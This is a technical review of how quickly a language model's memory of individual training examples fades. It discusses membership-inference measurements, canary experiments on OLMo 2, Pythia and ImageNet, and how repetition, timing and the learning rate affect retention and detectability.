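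**Domain spillover** shows up as a gain on documents that were never planted. It is harder to spot because it arises even when the control is nearly perfect. In the OLMo 2 experiment, unseen arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token, which distorted the shared cut-off and exceeded the 0.0232 effect of inserting an arXiv paper. ArXiv supplied about 90% of the planted tokens, and held-out documents from the other sources gained less, with 0.0107 for Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for StackExchange posts. Comparing inserted documents with the control alone would have roughly doubled the headline effect. An experiment therefore needs held-out documents from the same source as well as a control.

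Some of that shift could come from differences between the machines. AI2 used 256 GPUs, while Banaei and colleagues used 16 and different software for some of the arithmetic. A shared seed fixes the order of the data but doesn't make every calculation identical. These differences affect both partners in a pair, so they should largely cancel in the average effect, but they can still add noise to individual scores.

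Retention can be overestimated if the first checkpoint after an insertion comes too late to capture the peak. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, the first reading came an average of 495 steps after insertion, when some of the trace had probably faded. Suppose a trace is 0.10 immediately after exposure, 0.08 at the first checkpoint and 0.02 at the end. Calculated from the checkpoints, retention is 25% of the peak, but the true figure is 20%. Banaei and colleagues therefore treat their retention figures as upper bounds. A researcher can test for this problem by comparing documents inserted shortly before a checkpoint with those inserted shortly after the previous one. If the first group has higher first readings, the checkpoints are missing part of the peak. Saving an extra checkpoint immediately after planting avoids the problem.

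The number of non-members limits how precisely anyone can set a threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, 100 non-members allow one false alarm, so the threshold depends on one or two scores. Replacing a single unusual document could change the detection rate substantially. The relative sampling error in the number of false alarms is roughly one divided by the square root of that number, or 100% for one false alarm and 18% for 30. Mitchell and colleagues held back 3,000 canaries, enough for 30 false alarms at this rate, and ignored thresholds that flagged fewer than 30 canaries in total.

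The main OLMo 2 comparison has 4,832 held-out documents, which allows 48 false alarms. The groups that test repeated exposure are much smaller, with about 100 pairs per copy count and only 40 at 32 copies, so Banaei and colleagues treat the high detection rates in those groups as evidence of strong detectability rather than as precise figures.

### How good a reference has to be

Banaei and colleagues also tested the attack with weaker references that an outsider might have. One was another AI2 run that used the same data in a different random order. The other was the published checkpoint from which the training stage began.

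| Reference model | AUC | Documents caught at 1% false positives | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact control, same seed | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Same recipe, different seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Checkpoint from before the stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |

The run with a different seed has an advantage over chance of 0.245, which is 92% of the exact control's 0.267. Changing the data order has little effect on the scores of documents that neither run trained on, which differed between the two seeds by 0.0001 nats per token on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. The seed accounts for only about 12% of the pair-to-pair variance in the effect of insertion.

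The gap is wider for claims about individual documents when each type of document has its own threshold. The run with a different seed catches 8.2% of inserted documents, compared with 16.5% for the exact control. Even 8.2% may overstate what an outsider could detect, because this reference run used AI2's exact data mixture, which someone working from a published description might not be able to reproduce.

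The older checkpoint does much worse because the target model has since trained on another 50 billion tokens. Over that period, some documents became much easier to predict and others barely changed, whether or not the model trained on them. A reference saved before planting, like the one Jagielski and colleagues used to adjust their ImageNet scores for difficulty, also becomes less like the target with every further step. Over a long run, part of the fall in a decay curve measured this way could come from the outdated reference. Comparing each checkpoint with a control at the same step avoids this.

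## How fast a trace fades after one exposure

The OLMo 2 experiment provides the most detailed measurement of fading after a single exposure. Banaei and colleagues lined up each document's scores by the time since it entered training. The average trace jumped at the first checkpoint after the exposure and then shrank.

| Updates since exposure | Tokens trained on since then | Retention |
|---|---|---|
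| 1,000 to 2,000 | 2 to 4 billion | 68% |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 8 to 13 billion | 39% |
| 12,000 to 16,000 | 25 to 34 billion | 19% |

The decline comes from later updates overwriting what the exposure added. It does not come from the control getting better at the document, because the two runs train on almost identical data after the exposure.

All three percentages are upper bounds because they are relative to the first reading, which comes an average of 495 updates after the exposure. Retention falls from 100% at that reading to 68% at about 1,500 updates, so the trace halves about every 1,800 updates over this period. If it faded at the same rate before the first reading, the recorded peak was about 83% of the true peak, and the last figure in the table should be roughly 16% instead of 19%. The real error is probably larger, since traces tend to fade fastest at the start.

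### Why the finished model hides the fading

Fading is hard to see from the final checkpoint alone. Banaei and colleagues compared each document's trace at the end of the run with the update at which they had inserted it. For documents inserted in the first 90% of the run, the final trace rose by only 0.00036 nats per token for every 1,000 updates that insertion was delayed. A document from update 2,000 looked about as detectable as one from update 20,000. A researcher with only the final checkpoint would naturally conclude that the model forgets nothing, even over 45 billion tokens of further training.

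The time at which a document is inserted affects both the size of its trace and how much of the trace survives. The learning rate in this stage starts at about 0.000074 and falls linearly to zero. An early document therefore moves the weights further than a late one, but many more updates follow that can undo the change, and the first of them are also large.

| Time of insertion | Peak trace (nats per token) | Retention at the end | Trace at the end |
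|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | about 0.018 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. For a document of 1,000 tokens, the early trace shrinks from about 120 bits to 26, and the late one from about 31 bits to 26. Because both end at the same size, you can't tell from the final model that the early trace faded more.

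The cancellation depends on this learning-rate schedule. With a constant rate, the peaks would presumably have been similar, and the most recent documents would have been the easiest to detect at the end. Even with this schedule, the cancellation is not exact. The average trace across all documents at the end of the run is 0.0221, so those inserted between updates 4,000 and 20,000 must have finished somewhat above 0.018.

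If examples seen early and late in training are equally detectable at the end, there may have been no forgetting, or early examples may have left stronger traces that then faded heavily to the same level. Only checkpoints saved soon after each exposure can distinguish these cases.

Earlier studies disagreed about the effect of training order. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open language models with published checkpoints and training data, tested whether models were more likely to memorise text from some parts of training. It prompted the models with the openings of training sequences and counted how many sequences in each batch they continued correctly. If position made no difference, those counts should follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare, independent events produce. The study found no effect of position.

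*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) reports a different result for the same models. It compares checkpoints over the course of training and estimates that text leaves a stronger immediate trace when it comes early, but that the final batches are the most memorised at the end of training. The paper attributes the disagreement to different measures and statistical methods. It also reports that the lasting part of the trace levels off after 25,000 steps. The OLMo 2 stage lasts 23,852 updates, which is too short to test for such a plateau.

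### Estimating a half-life, and why not to trust it

A half-life is the time a trace takes to lose half its size. If fading were exponential, a trace would lose the same fraction in every 1,000 updates, and its half-life would be the same wherever on the curve someone measured it. Two retention readings are enough for an estimate:

half-life = updates between the readings × ln 2 / ln(earlier retention / later retention)

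Taking the midpoint of each range, the OLMo 2 readings are 68% at 1,500 updates, 39% at 5,000 and 19% at 14,000. The first pair gives

3,500 × 0.693 / ln(68/39) ≈ 4,400 updates

and the second gives

9,000 × 0.693 / ln(39/19) ≈ 8,700 updates.

The half-life roughly doubles, so a single exponential does not fit. Using the first estimate to predict retention at 14,000 updates gives about 9%, less than half the measured figure, so extrapolating from a short measurement would make the data look safer than it is.

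The three readings can't show that fading slows down as a trace ages, because they describe different sets of documents. The last reading includes only documents followed by at least 12,000 updates, which limits it to the first half of the run. The first reading covers almost the whole run, including late documents that barely faded. Documents from the first half alone had probably lost more than 32% of their peak after 1,500 updates.

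The learning rate also falls as each document ages, so two documents of the same age can have been through very different amounts of training. The learning rate summed over the 5,000 updates after an exposure at update 2,000 is about 4.5 times as large as the sum over the 5,000 updates after an exposure at update 17,000.

Traces of documents inserted before update 4,000 were still at 21% of their peak at the end of the run, around 20,000 updates or more after exposure. That is no lower than the 19% average at 12,000 to 16,000 updates. Part of the trace may be permanent, or it may have stopped fading because the weights had almost stopped changing, since the last 4,000 updates account for only about 3% of the stage's summed learning rate. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

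*Octen-WebGR* (2026) provides direct evidence that the number of steps is a poor measure of an example's age. It describes a language model with about 4 billion weights that answers search queries by generating the identifier of a web page from memory. The model's developers compared how well it retained pairs of queries and pages with the sum of the learning rates over all the steps after a pair's last exposure. The right page stayed among the model's top ten answers until the sum reached about 0.29. Pairs were half forgotten at 0.42 and forgotten above about 0.56.

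In one training round, the model trained for 5,900 more steps after its last exposure to some pairs, but at a low learning rate, and it retained them as well as pairs from later in the round. The paper concludes that "steps are the wrong unit". Its thresholds should not be carried over to OLMo 2, because they come from one model and one task and many of the pairs had more than one exposure, but its method can be. Anyone plotting a decay curve from a run with a changing learning rate should also plot it against the summed rate, and should show early and late exposures separately.

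*Octen-WebGR* also reports that the best time for an exposure is late in training, while the learning rate is still at least about a quarter of its peak. This fits the OLMo 2 pattern, in which, for most of the run, documents inserted later leave a slightly larger final trace, but those inserted at the very end leave a smaller one.

### One passage in one batch

The OLMo 2 figures describe thousands of documents planted together. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the effect of a single row in a single batch. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, four for each of eight random seeds. The four models with the same seed had identical weights up to step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate reached its peak. At that step, three of them each received a different 194-token passage in one of the batch's 256 rows. One passage was about a real person whose name appears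 four times in the training data, one was about an invented person, and one was random characters. The fourth model's batch was left unchanged.

Speck and Shepard trained some runs on a passage about an invented person and others on a passage about a real person. To measure what the models had learned from the invented-person passage, they scored both groups on it and compared the results. They did the same with the real-person passage. Comparing the two groups cancels any effect that planting a passage has regardless of its content.

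Fifty steps after the exposure, the models that had seen a passage had a lower loss on it, by 0.039 for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one. The loss was lower for all eight seeds. At the end of training, the differences were 0.0095 and −0.0093, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

This is limited evidence of complete forgetting. With eight seeds, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a final difference of 0.025 for the invented person. It would very probably have detected a trace that had kept all of its early size, but might well have missed one that had kept half. For the real person, the difference had to be 0.079 to have the same chance of being detected. That is larger than the trace was after 50 steps, so the test would probably have missed the trace even if none of it had faded. The results are compatible with a trace that vanished and with one that kept about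 a fifth of its peak, as in OLMo 2.

At the end of training, models that had received one planted passage differed from the unplanted control by up to 0.052 on a passage they had never seen, which is more than either passage's own trace at 50 steps. A researcher who compared the planted runs only with the control could have mistaken this drift for a lasting memory.

Distance between the weights is also a poor measure of what remains. The run with the planted passage about the invented person and its control were 1.38 apart at step 249 and about 237 apart at the end, which is 44% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. The figure was within 2% of this for the other two passages, including the random characters. The weights moved further apart while the trace of the passage shrank, so a large difference in weights does not mean that a model still contains detectable information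 about an example.

### Earlier work: recognition outlasts recall

Before these experiments, the main evidence on brief exposures came from models that had already finished pretraining. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) adapted tests from experimental psychology for 19 models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. The models trained on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to be in their original training data.

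The recognition test checked whether a model had a lower loss on a studied sentence than on a new one. This is a membership test, and its accuracy on randomly paired sentences estimates the AUC. After one exposure, almost all the models were highly accurate, even when the new sentence differed from the studied one only by one synonym. In the recall test, a model had to complete a sentence from its first half. No model came close to perfect recall after one exposure, but most managed it for ordinary sentences after three.

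Orhan's models recognized sentences after one exposure much better than OLMo 2 recognized planted documents, where even the exact control gave an AUC of 0.767. The training settings explain much of the gap. Orhan trained the models only on the study sentences and tried many learning rates and batch sizes to get the best memory. In OLMo 2, a planted document shared its batch with hundreds of other chunks, and the learning rate was whatever the official recipe had reached at that point. Orhan's figures are therefore closer to the maximum for a single exposure than to the typical result.

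To test retention, Orhan continued training GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on sentences from CNN and Daily Mail news stories for up to 100,000 updates. Recall fell steeply over about the first 10 updates and then declined slowly. It was still above chance for ordinary sentences after 100,000 updates, but for random words and random strings it had fallen to chance after about 10 updates. The model retained recognition much better than recall. It could still tell the random-word sequences it had studied from new ones long after it could no longer recite them.

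Orhan ran this test after three exposures, so it does not give a decay rate for a single exposure. It does show that recall can fall to chance while a membership test on the same model and text still succeeds. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) later found a similar gap with repeated training. Facts that a model could no longer use to answer any test question kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained when the model learned them.

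Some examples last longer than the averages suggest. Orhan found that the model recalled some sentences almost perfectly after 100,000 updates. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that later updates barely disturb some memorised sequences that appear at most five times in Pythia's training data.

### Earlier work: a straight line on a logarithmic axis

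In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used conditions much closer to real pretraining. They resumed training OLMo from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, using the original data plus 120 passages that GPT-4 had written about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. The model trained on 40 of the passages once, on 40 ten times at intervals of 100 steps, and on 40 ten times in different paraphrases.

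For each passage they measured the log-probability of short phrases that completed its sentences, together with paraphrased versions and statements that the model would have to infer from the passage. Because the optimiser keeps a running average of past gradients, the gain from an exposure builds up over several steps. Chang and colleagues therefore took the peak to be the highest log-probability in the 50 steps after the exposure, and defined

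retention after t steps = (log-probability t steps after the peak − log-probability before the first exposure) / (peak log-probability − log-probability before the first exposure)

After a single exposure, the log-probability jumped immediately and then fell. The published decay rates, however, come from the passages shown ten times. For these, retention fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps over the 1,500 steps measured. With exact repeats and the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the 7-billion-weight model lost about 25 percentage points of the peak for each tenfold increase in steps. The fitted line passes through roughly 85% of the peak at 10 steps, 60% at 100 and 35% at 1,000.

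If the line continued, it would reach zero after about 25,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens, but that is nearly 17 times the measured range, and there is little reason to trust it that far. Chang and colleagues call the relationship a power law, but the equation they fit is a straight line in the logarithm of time. The distinction matters for privacy because such a line reaches zero at a definite point, while a true power law keeps falling without reaching it.

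The OLMo 2 averages match neither a straight line in the logarithm of time nor a power law. Drawn through the first two readings, the line predicts 14% retention at 14,000 updates and the power law predicts 24%, while the measured figure is 19%. The three readings mix documents from different parts of the run, so they can't confirm or rule out either shape.

The two experiments also define retention differently. Chang and colleagues had no control run, so their retention figure includes any general change in how well the model predicts that kind of text. They tested phrases a few words long, not whole documents.

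The two studies agree that the learning rate is important. Chang and colleagues found that exactly repeated passages faded more slowly in the checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, losing about 20 points per tenfold increase in steps instead of 25. The learning rate at that point in the run was less than half what it was at 500 billion tokens. When they repeated the measurement with the same constant rate for all three checkpoints, and a smaller batch to save computing time, the passages no longer faded more slowly in the latest checkpoint than in the others.

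## How fast a trace fades after repeated exposure

Much of the text that people worry about appears in training data more than once. News sites republish each other's stories, forum users quote old posts, and training for many epochs repeats every example. Repetition makes an example easier to detect right after training on it. It might also make the trace fade more slowly, which would matter more for estimating when old data stops being sensitive.

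### The first measurements

Jagielski and colleagues published early decay curves for repeated examples in 2022, covering images, speech and text. For images, they inserted a batch of pictures ten times at a single point in ImageNet training, then measured the precision of a membership attack at a 10% false-positive rate. Precision fell below 70% after about 20,000 steps, or four epochs. In a pool with equal numbers of inserted and unseen pictures, 70% precision means the attack identified about 23% of the inserted ones, compared with 10% for guessing. For pictures inserted only once, precision was already below 70% after 200 steps.

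The classifier's accuracy on the repeated pictures stopped falling by about 20,000 steps, but the attack's precision was still 70% at that point. The loss took longer to settle and matched the attack's results better. Studies that use accuracy to decide when a model has forgotten its data may therefore date the forgetting too early.

The speech experiment used LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks. Jagielski and colleagues put 20 copies of each canary in the dataset and removed them after 50,000 steps. The average exposure score fell from 14.0 to 5.6 over the next 10,000 steps, so the canaries became about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, the score was about 2, slightly above that of a canary the model never trained on.

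The model in that experiment saw each canary far more than 20 times, because it trained on the whole dataset, with its 20 copies of each canary, many times before the canaries were removed. LibriSpeech has about 280,000 training utterances and each batch held 2,048, so one epoch took fewer than 140 steps. By step 50,000 the model had completed more than 350 epochs and seen each canary roughly 7,000 times. Most of the advantage over guessing still disappeared within 10,000 steps of the canaries' removal.

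For text, Jagielski and colleagues trained a language model with 110 million weights for one epoch on C4, a large collection of web pages. The canaries were random tokens, with 1 to 100 copies in a single batch. Their exposure scores reached only about 2, then returned to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 steps at most. A score of 2 puts a canary only a quarter of the way down the list of candidates, so the result shows how quickly a weak trace disappears, but not how quickly a strong one does.

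### What each extra copy adds

Banaei and colleagues used a matched control to measure how repetition affects OLMo 2. They inserted arXiv papers between 1 and 32 times, spreading the copies over the training stage and never putting two copies of a paper in the same batch. At the end of the stage, the average trace was almost exactly proportional to the number of copies.

| Copies | Trace (nats per token) | Trace per copy | Documents caught at 1% false positives |
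|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.0198 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.0201 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.0199 | 79% |

The trace reached 0.3281 at 16 copies and 0.7258 at 32. Banaei and colleagues fitted a power of the copy count to all six values and found a best exponent of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.04), with no sign of the effect levelling off. At 32 copies, each token was about twice as probable as in the control. For a paper of 1,000 tokens, this lowers the total loss by about 1,050 bits, which is less than a third of the roughly 3,600-bit reduction needed for the model to recite the paper, assuming a loss of 2.5 nats per token.

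The result was similar for Wikipedia pages that the model had already trained on before the stage began. One more exposure added 0.0164 nats per token, and four added 0.0669, or 4.1 times as much.

Detection improved more slowly than the trace grew, because repetition also increased the variation between documents. The trace was nearly seven times as large at eight copies as at one, but the spread across pairs of documents roughly doubled, from about 0.038 to 0.072. The attack first caught most of the documents between four and eight copies. The detection rates are uncertain, since each comes from about 100 pairs and the cut-off at eight copies is the score of one unseen paper. Even at eight copies, precision falls from 81% to 13% when the share of training documents in the pool falls from 5% to 0.2%.

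An attacker without a good reference model needs more copies of an example in the training data to detect it. Wei and colleagues ran the plain loss attack on their largest model, which has 8 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. For invented biographies, the AUC was 0.538 with one copy, 0.652 with four, 0.897 with 16 and 1.0 with 64.

The proportional growth in OLMo 2 also suggests that repetition does not slow fading. The copies were spread over the stage, so by the end each one had been fading for a different length of time. If every copy left its own trace and those traces faded independently, the traces of 32 copies would add up to 32 times the trace of one. The measured ratio was 31. If later copies had protected the traces of earlier ones, the ratio should have been higher.

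Two opposing effects could still have cancelled out. The model has less to learn from a text it already predicts well, so each new copy may add less to the trace, and slower fading could make up the difference. The trace per copy was about 14% higher at 32 copies than at 8, which might be a slight sign that repetition slows fading, though only 40 pairs of papers had that many copies. Banaei and colleagues published decay curves only for documents with a single exposure, so their results do not give a fading rate for repeated ones.

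### A higher start or a slower fall

If repetition only raises the starting height, simple arithmetic gives the extra time that a repeated example stays detectable. Suppose that one copy leaves a trace of size A, that r copies leave r times as much, and that any trace halves every H steps. After t steps,

trace = r × A × 2^(−t/H)

An attack stops working when the trace falls to some threshold θ. Solving for t gives

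time to reach the threshold = H × log₂(A/θ) + H × log₂(r)

On this model, r copies of an example extend the time its trace stays detectable by H × log₂(r) updates, where H is the half-life. Each doubling of the copy count therefore adds one half-life, so even heavy repetition delays fading only modestly. The earliest pair of single-exposure readings in OLMo 2 gives a half-life of 4,400 updates, at which ten copies would add about 14,600 updates and 1,000 copies about 44,000.

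The ImageNet results do not fit exponential decay with a constant half-life. The attack's precision fell to 70% after about 20,000 steps for examples with ten copies, but was already below that by step 200 for examples with one. The difference of at least 19,800 steps must equal log₂(10), or 3.3, half-lives, so the half-life must be about 6,000 steps or more. With a half-life of 6,000, a trace loses 97% of its size in 30,000 steps, and the attack should have been almost useless by step 50,000. In a similar run, its precision was still about 65% at that step.

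No constant half-life fits both ends of the curve for ten copies. A much longer half-life would explain the slow tail, but it would also mean that precision started barely above 70%, and Jagielski and colleagues report that it was very high at first. Precision also measures the trace only indirectly, because it depends on how far the two copies of the model have drifted apart for other reasons.

The decline in the speech canaries' scores also slowed, from 8.4 bits over the first 10,000 steps to 3.6 bits over the next 40,000. The learning rate cannot explain much of this, since Jagielski and colleagues' schedule lowered it by only about 30% between steps 50,000 and 100,000. *FOREVER* (2026) reports a similar pattern for whole tasks. When Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, trained on a sequence of tasks, its loss on earlier tasks rose about seven times faster per step at first than later.

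If a trace fades more slowly as it ages, extra copies keep it detectable for much longer. Suppose the trace shrinks in proportion to t^(−b) for some constant b. Then r copies multiply the time to reach the threshold by r^(1/b), whereas under a constant half-life they add a fixed number of steps. The single-exposure measurements from OLMo 2 give b between about 0.46 and 0.70, depending on which two measurements are used. With those values, ten copies would stay detectable for roughly 27 to 150 times as long as one. The ImageNet curves differ by a factor of at least 100, which fits only the upper part of that range.

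This agreement is loose, because the two experiments used different kinds of network and the OLMo 2 readings mix documents from different parts of the run. But it shows that repetition can keep an example detectable for much longer without slowing the fading, if the trace starts stronger and the curve flattens out. Jagielski and colleagues found that models "take much longer to forget" repeated examples, but they note that their measure of speed depends partly on how well the attack works at the start.

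To test whether repetition slows fading or only raises the peak, researchers can measure the loss against a control at each checkpoint and divide each curve by its own peak. If the curves for 1, 4 and 16 copies then match, repetition only raised the peak. If the curve for 16 copies stays above the others, repetition also slowed the fading. Precision and exposure scores don't suit this test because both have a maximum.

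Repeated text also fades. Eichin and colleagues compared memorised sequences in Pythia that appear many times in the training data with ones that appear only rarely. In both cases, the gradients within a sequence pointed in similar directions, which helped the model learn it. However, training on the rest of the data worked against the repeated sequences, and the model partly forgot them between copies. Eichin and colleagues argue that this is why the model needs so many copies to memorise them.

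### Forgetting 144 copies

The strongest evidence that a model can forget heavily repeated text comes from research on benchmark contamination, in which test questions leak into training data and inflate scores. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 124 million weights on web text and planted questions from seven standard benchmarks, with up to 144 copies of each. They held back 10,000 similar questions for comparison.

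They measure training length in multiples of Chinchilla, a unit named after a 2022 language model that had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. That ratio led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per weight, so for a model with 124 million weights, one multiple is about 2.5 billion tokens. Developers now often train well beyond one multiple. OLMo-7B, for example, trained on 17.5 times its Chinchilla amount.

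Bordt and colleagues trained on clean text for one multiple, planted the questions during the second, and returned to clean text for the rest of the run. The gap in loss between planted and held-back questions peaked at the end of the second multiple. One multiple later it had shrunk a lot, but the model still answered the planted questions more accurately, including those with only four copies. After five multiples of clean text, or about 12.5 billion tokens, the model was no more accurate on the planted questions, even those with 144 copies, than on the held-back ones.

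In a separate run of the same small model, Bordt and colleagues scattered copies of the questions throughout one multiple of training. The model answered 42% of unseen questions correctly, 48% of those with four copies in the training data and 96% of those with 144. In the longer run, training on enough clean text completely removed an advantage of this kind.

"Completely" here refers to accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The ImageNet experiment showed that a membership attack can still work after accuracy has settled, and Bordt and colleagues did not run such an attack. They note that differences of one or two percentage points fall within their margin of error, so they could have missed a small remaining trace. They also warn that the result may not apply to privacy, because random strings and details that identify one person may fade differently from test questions.

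An experiment with larger models used checkpoints from the middle of OLMo's pretraining. The researchers inserted four copies each of four benchmarks into the training of OLMo-7B, which raised its accuracy on them by an average of 17 percentage points. They then resumed normal training for 25,000 steps, or about 105 billion tokens, and 87% of the gain disappeared. On WinoGrande and ARC-Easy, the model was no longer significantly better than before the contamination. On HellaSwag and PiQA, it kept an advantage of about two percentage points.

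OLMo-1B gained 15 points from the same treatment and lost 96% of the gain over much less training. When Bordt and colleagues stretched the smaller model's curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the two models' sizes, the curves lined up closely. This suggests that a model with more weights needs proportionally more text to forget the same thing. The 10,000 steps that cleared the C4 canaries from a model with 110 million weights are therefore a poor guide for a model 60 times as large. The comparison covers only two sizes, and the rule may not hold for bigger models.

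The same number of copies can matter in a short run and not in a longer one. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, twelve copies of each question gave the 124-million-weight model an advantage of 18 points when it trained for two multiples in total, and no measurable advantage when it trained for 15. Wei and colleagues found the same dilution with other kinds of text. They planted identical copies in runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and their 8-billion-weight model memorised less in the longer run on nearly every test. A longer run widens the gaps between copies and puts more clean text after the last one.

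### Do spaced copies last longer?

People remember material better when they study it at intervals than when they repeat it all at once, which psychologists call the spacing effect. If neural networks behave the same way, a text that appears in ten scattered documents would stay detectable longer than one that appears ten times in a single batch, and an experiment that plants its copies together would underestimate how long scattered copies last.

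*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) proposes a version of this idea as a rule for reusing training data. It assumes that a model retains what it learned from an example for a period called the memorisation window. Repeating the example during this window teaches the model little, while repeating it afterwards refreshes a trace that has started to fade. The paper aims to make training efficient, and it measures retention by how stable the loss is, not by whether anyone can extract the text.

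Any benefit from spacing repeats may simply come from having seen the example more recently. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) simulated a store of memories that become noisier with age. The store retained 99% of items with widely spaced repeats but only 23% of items whose repeats came all at once, because the widely spaced items always had a recent copy, while every copy of the others was old. The paper acknowledges that this shows only that the newest copy dominates. The simulation did not train a neural network, but recency can confound training experiments in the same way, so a fair test of spacing has to match the copies on how recent they are.

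In the runs where the questions were scattered at random, Bordt and colleagues grouped them by the average position of their copies. As expected, the model had the smallest advantage on questions whose copies tended to come early. It had the largest advantage on questions whose average position was near the middle rather than late. The researchers interpret the middle group as the questions with the most evenly spread copies, and conclude that spacing helps the model remember.

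That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. An average position in the middle can also come from copies clustered there. If the learning rate fell during the run, as it usually does, late copies would have moved the weights less, and the middle could be the best position for that reason alone. The developers of Octen-WebGR similarly reported that the best time for an exposure is late in training but before the learning rate becomes too low.

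Banaei and colleagues inserted four copies of each of 60 papers into OLMo 2's training data within a window covering 1% of the stage, or about 240 updates. At the end, the average trace of these papers was 0.0757 nats per token, compared with 0.0802 for papers whose four copies were spread across the stage. If traces varied as much in the first group as in the second, the standard error of the difference is about 0.009, twice the difference itself.

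The four packed copies left 3.3 times the trace of one copy, so the later copies added substantially to it. If a memorisation window exists in this setting, 240 updates should be well inside it, because a single exposure keeps around two thirds of its first measured trace for more than 1,000 updates. The later copies should then have added much less than they did. Detection was lower for the packed papers, at 22% against 41%, but with only 60 pairs, the cut-off depends on a single high-scoring unseen paper.

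If each copy leaves a separate trace and the traces add up, packed copies should leave the same trace on average as spread copies, provided the packed windows are scattered over the run. The result in OLMo 2 is consistent with this, as is Jagielski and colleagues' finding that ten exposures of an ImageNet picture faded at about the same rate whether they came all at once or once per epoch. These experiments give little evidence that spacing copies has a benefit beyond the effect of having a recent copy, although neither could detect a small benefit.

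Varying the wording of the copies may matter more than varying their timing. Chang and colleagues fitted fading curves to passages about invented subjects that OLMo-7B had trained on ten times, either word for word or in different paraphrases. They extended each curve to the point where no trace would remain, which came later for the paraphrased passages in seven of nine comparisons across three stages of pretraining and three kinds of test question. Because the curves extend far beyond the 1,500 steps measured, they are more informative about which passages last longer than about how much longer. Bordt and colleagues tested only exact copies, so they could have underestimated how long reworded ones last.

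### Early copies and late copies

Wei and colleagues tested this directly in their timed runs, which confined the planted texts to one part of training. The billion-weight model that trained on all the copies in the first quarter did not have them memorised at the end of training. Across its checkpoints, memorisation of the texts with 256 copies peaked once the model had trained on all the copies, then declined.

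After the first quarter, this model trained on another 75 billion tokens without the planted texts, a little over three Chinchilla multiples. The result roughly agrees with Bordt and colleagues' smaller model, which lost its advantage between one and five multiples after the last copy. Neither experiment rules out that a membership attack with a close reference model could still find a trace.

When all the copies were in the last quarter of training, the final model memorised more of the planted texts, and more of them were extractable, than when the copies were spread over the whole run. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that even spacing produces the most durable memories. The result is expected if each copy leaves its own fading trace and the traces add up. The late copies' traces all had little time to fade, while three quarters of the evenly spread copies came earlier, so their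 traces had longer to fade.

In Bordt and colleagues' data, copies appeared at random points in training, so few questions had all their copies near the end. The data therefore could not clearly show what happens when all the copies come late. Wei and colleagues controlled the timing, so their result is the better guide to that case.

Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early in training to reduce the risk of memorisation. Their results support this when the model then trains on a large amount of other text. The approach doesn't protect whatever data comes last, and it only works if no copies of the sensitive text appear later, which is hard to guarantee for material scraped from the web.

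*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, reports a similar effect of recency in a larger model, OLMo 2 13B. Data from the cooldown, a final phase in which the learning rate falls towards zero, was significantly easier to extract than earlier data, although the model had trained on it fewer times.

This is consistent with Banaei and colleagues' finding that the timing of an insertion within OLMo 2 1B's final stage barely affected the trace at the end. They compared documents within one stage of 50 billion tokens, while the workshop paper compares that kind of stage with the much longer pretraining before it. Recency may not be the only cause of the gap, because the final stage also uses a different mixture of data, and some kinds of text are easier to extract no matter when the model trains on them. Planting the same texts in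 both phases, as Wei and colleagues did with quarters of a run, would show how much of the gap comes from timing.

Developers sometimes train several versions of a model and average their weights to produce the final one. The workshop paper also found that the averaged OLMo 2 models had losses that suggested less overfitting, yet an attacker who supplied the opening of a training text could often extract more from them than from any of the versions averaged. A decay curve from the checkpoints of one version can therefore understate how much an attacker could extract from the released model, so a developer who averages weights should repeat the extraction test on the averaged model.

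## Training settings that change the speed of forgetting

Putting sensitive text early in a training run only helps if the rest of the run erases it. The speed of forgetting depends partly on the text and partly on settings that developers usually choose for other reasons, such as learning rate, weight decay, model size and the amount of new data.

### Learning rate

In the ImageNet experiment, Jagielski and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 and cut it tenfold every 30 epochs. They injected pictures shortly before and shortly after the cut at epoch 60. The model forgot the pictures injected before the cut much more slowly than those injected after it. For pictures injected in epoch 59, the attack still had high precision 14,000 steps later.

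The reason is that a picture used just before the cut moves the weights ten times as far as it would just after, and all the updates that could undo its effect are small. The cut at epoch 60 took the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001, so the rates over the next 14,000 steps add up to 14, instead of 140 at the old rate. By this measure, those steps cause only about as much forgetting of a picture used on the last step before the cut as 1,400 steps at the old rate would. The learning rate in OLMo 2 falls gradually, which protects late documents in the same way.

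Raising or lowering the learning rate for the whole run had no significant effect on the speed of forgetting on ImageNet. The update from a training image and the later updates that overwrite it grow or shrink together, so their relative size stays the same.

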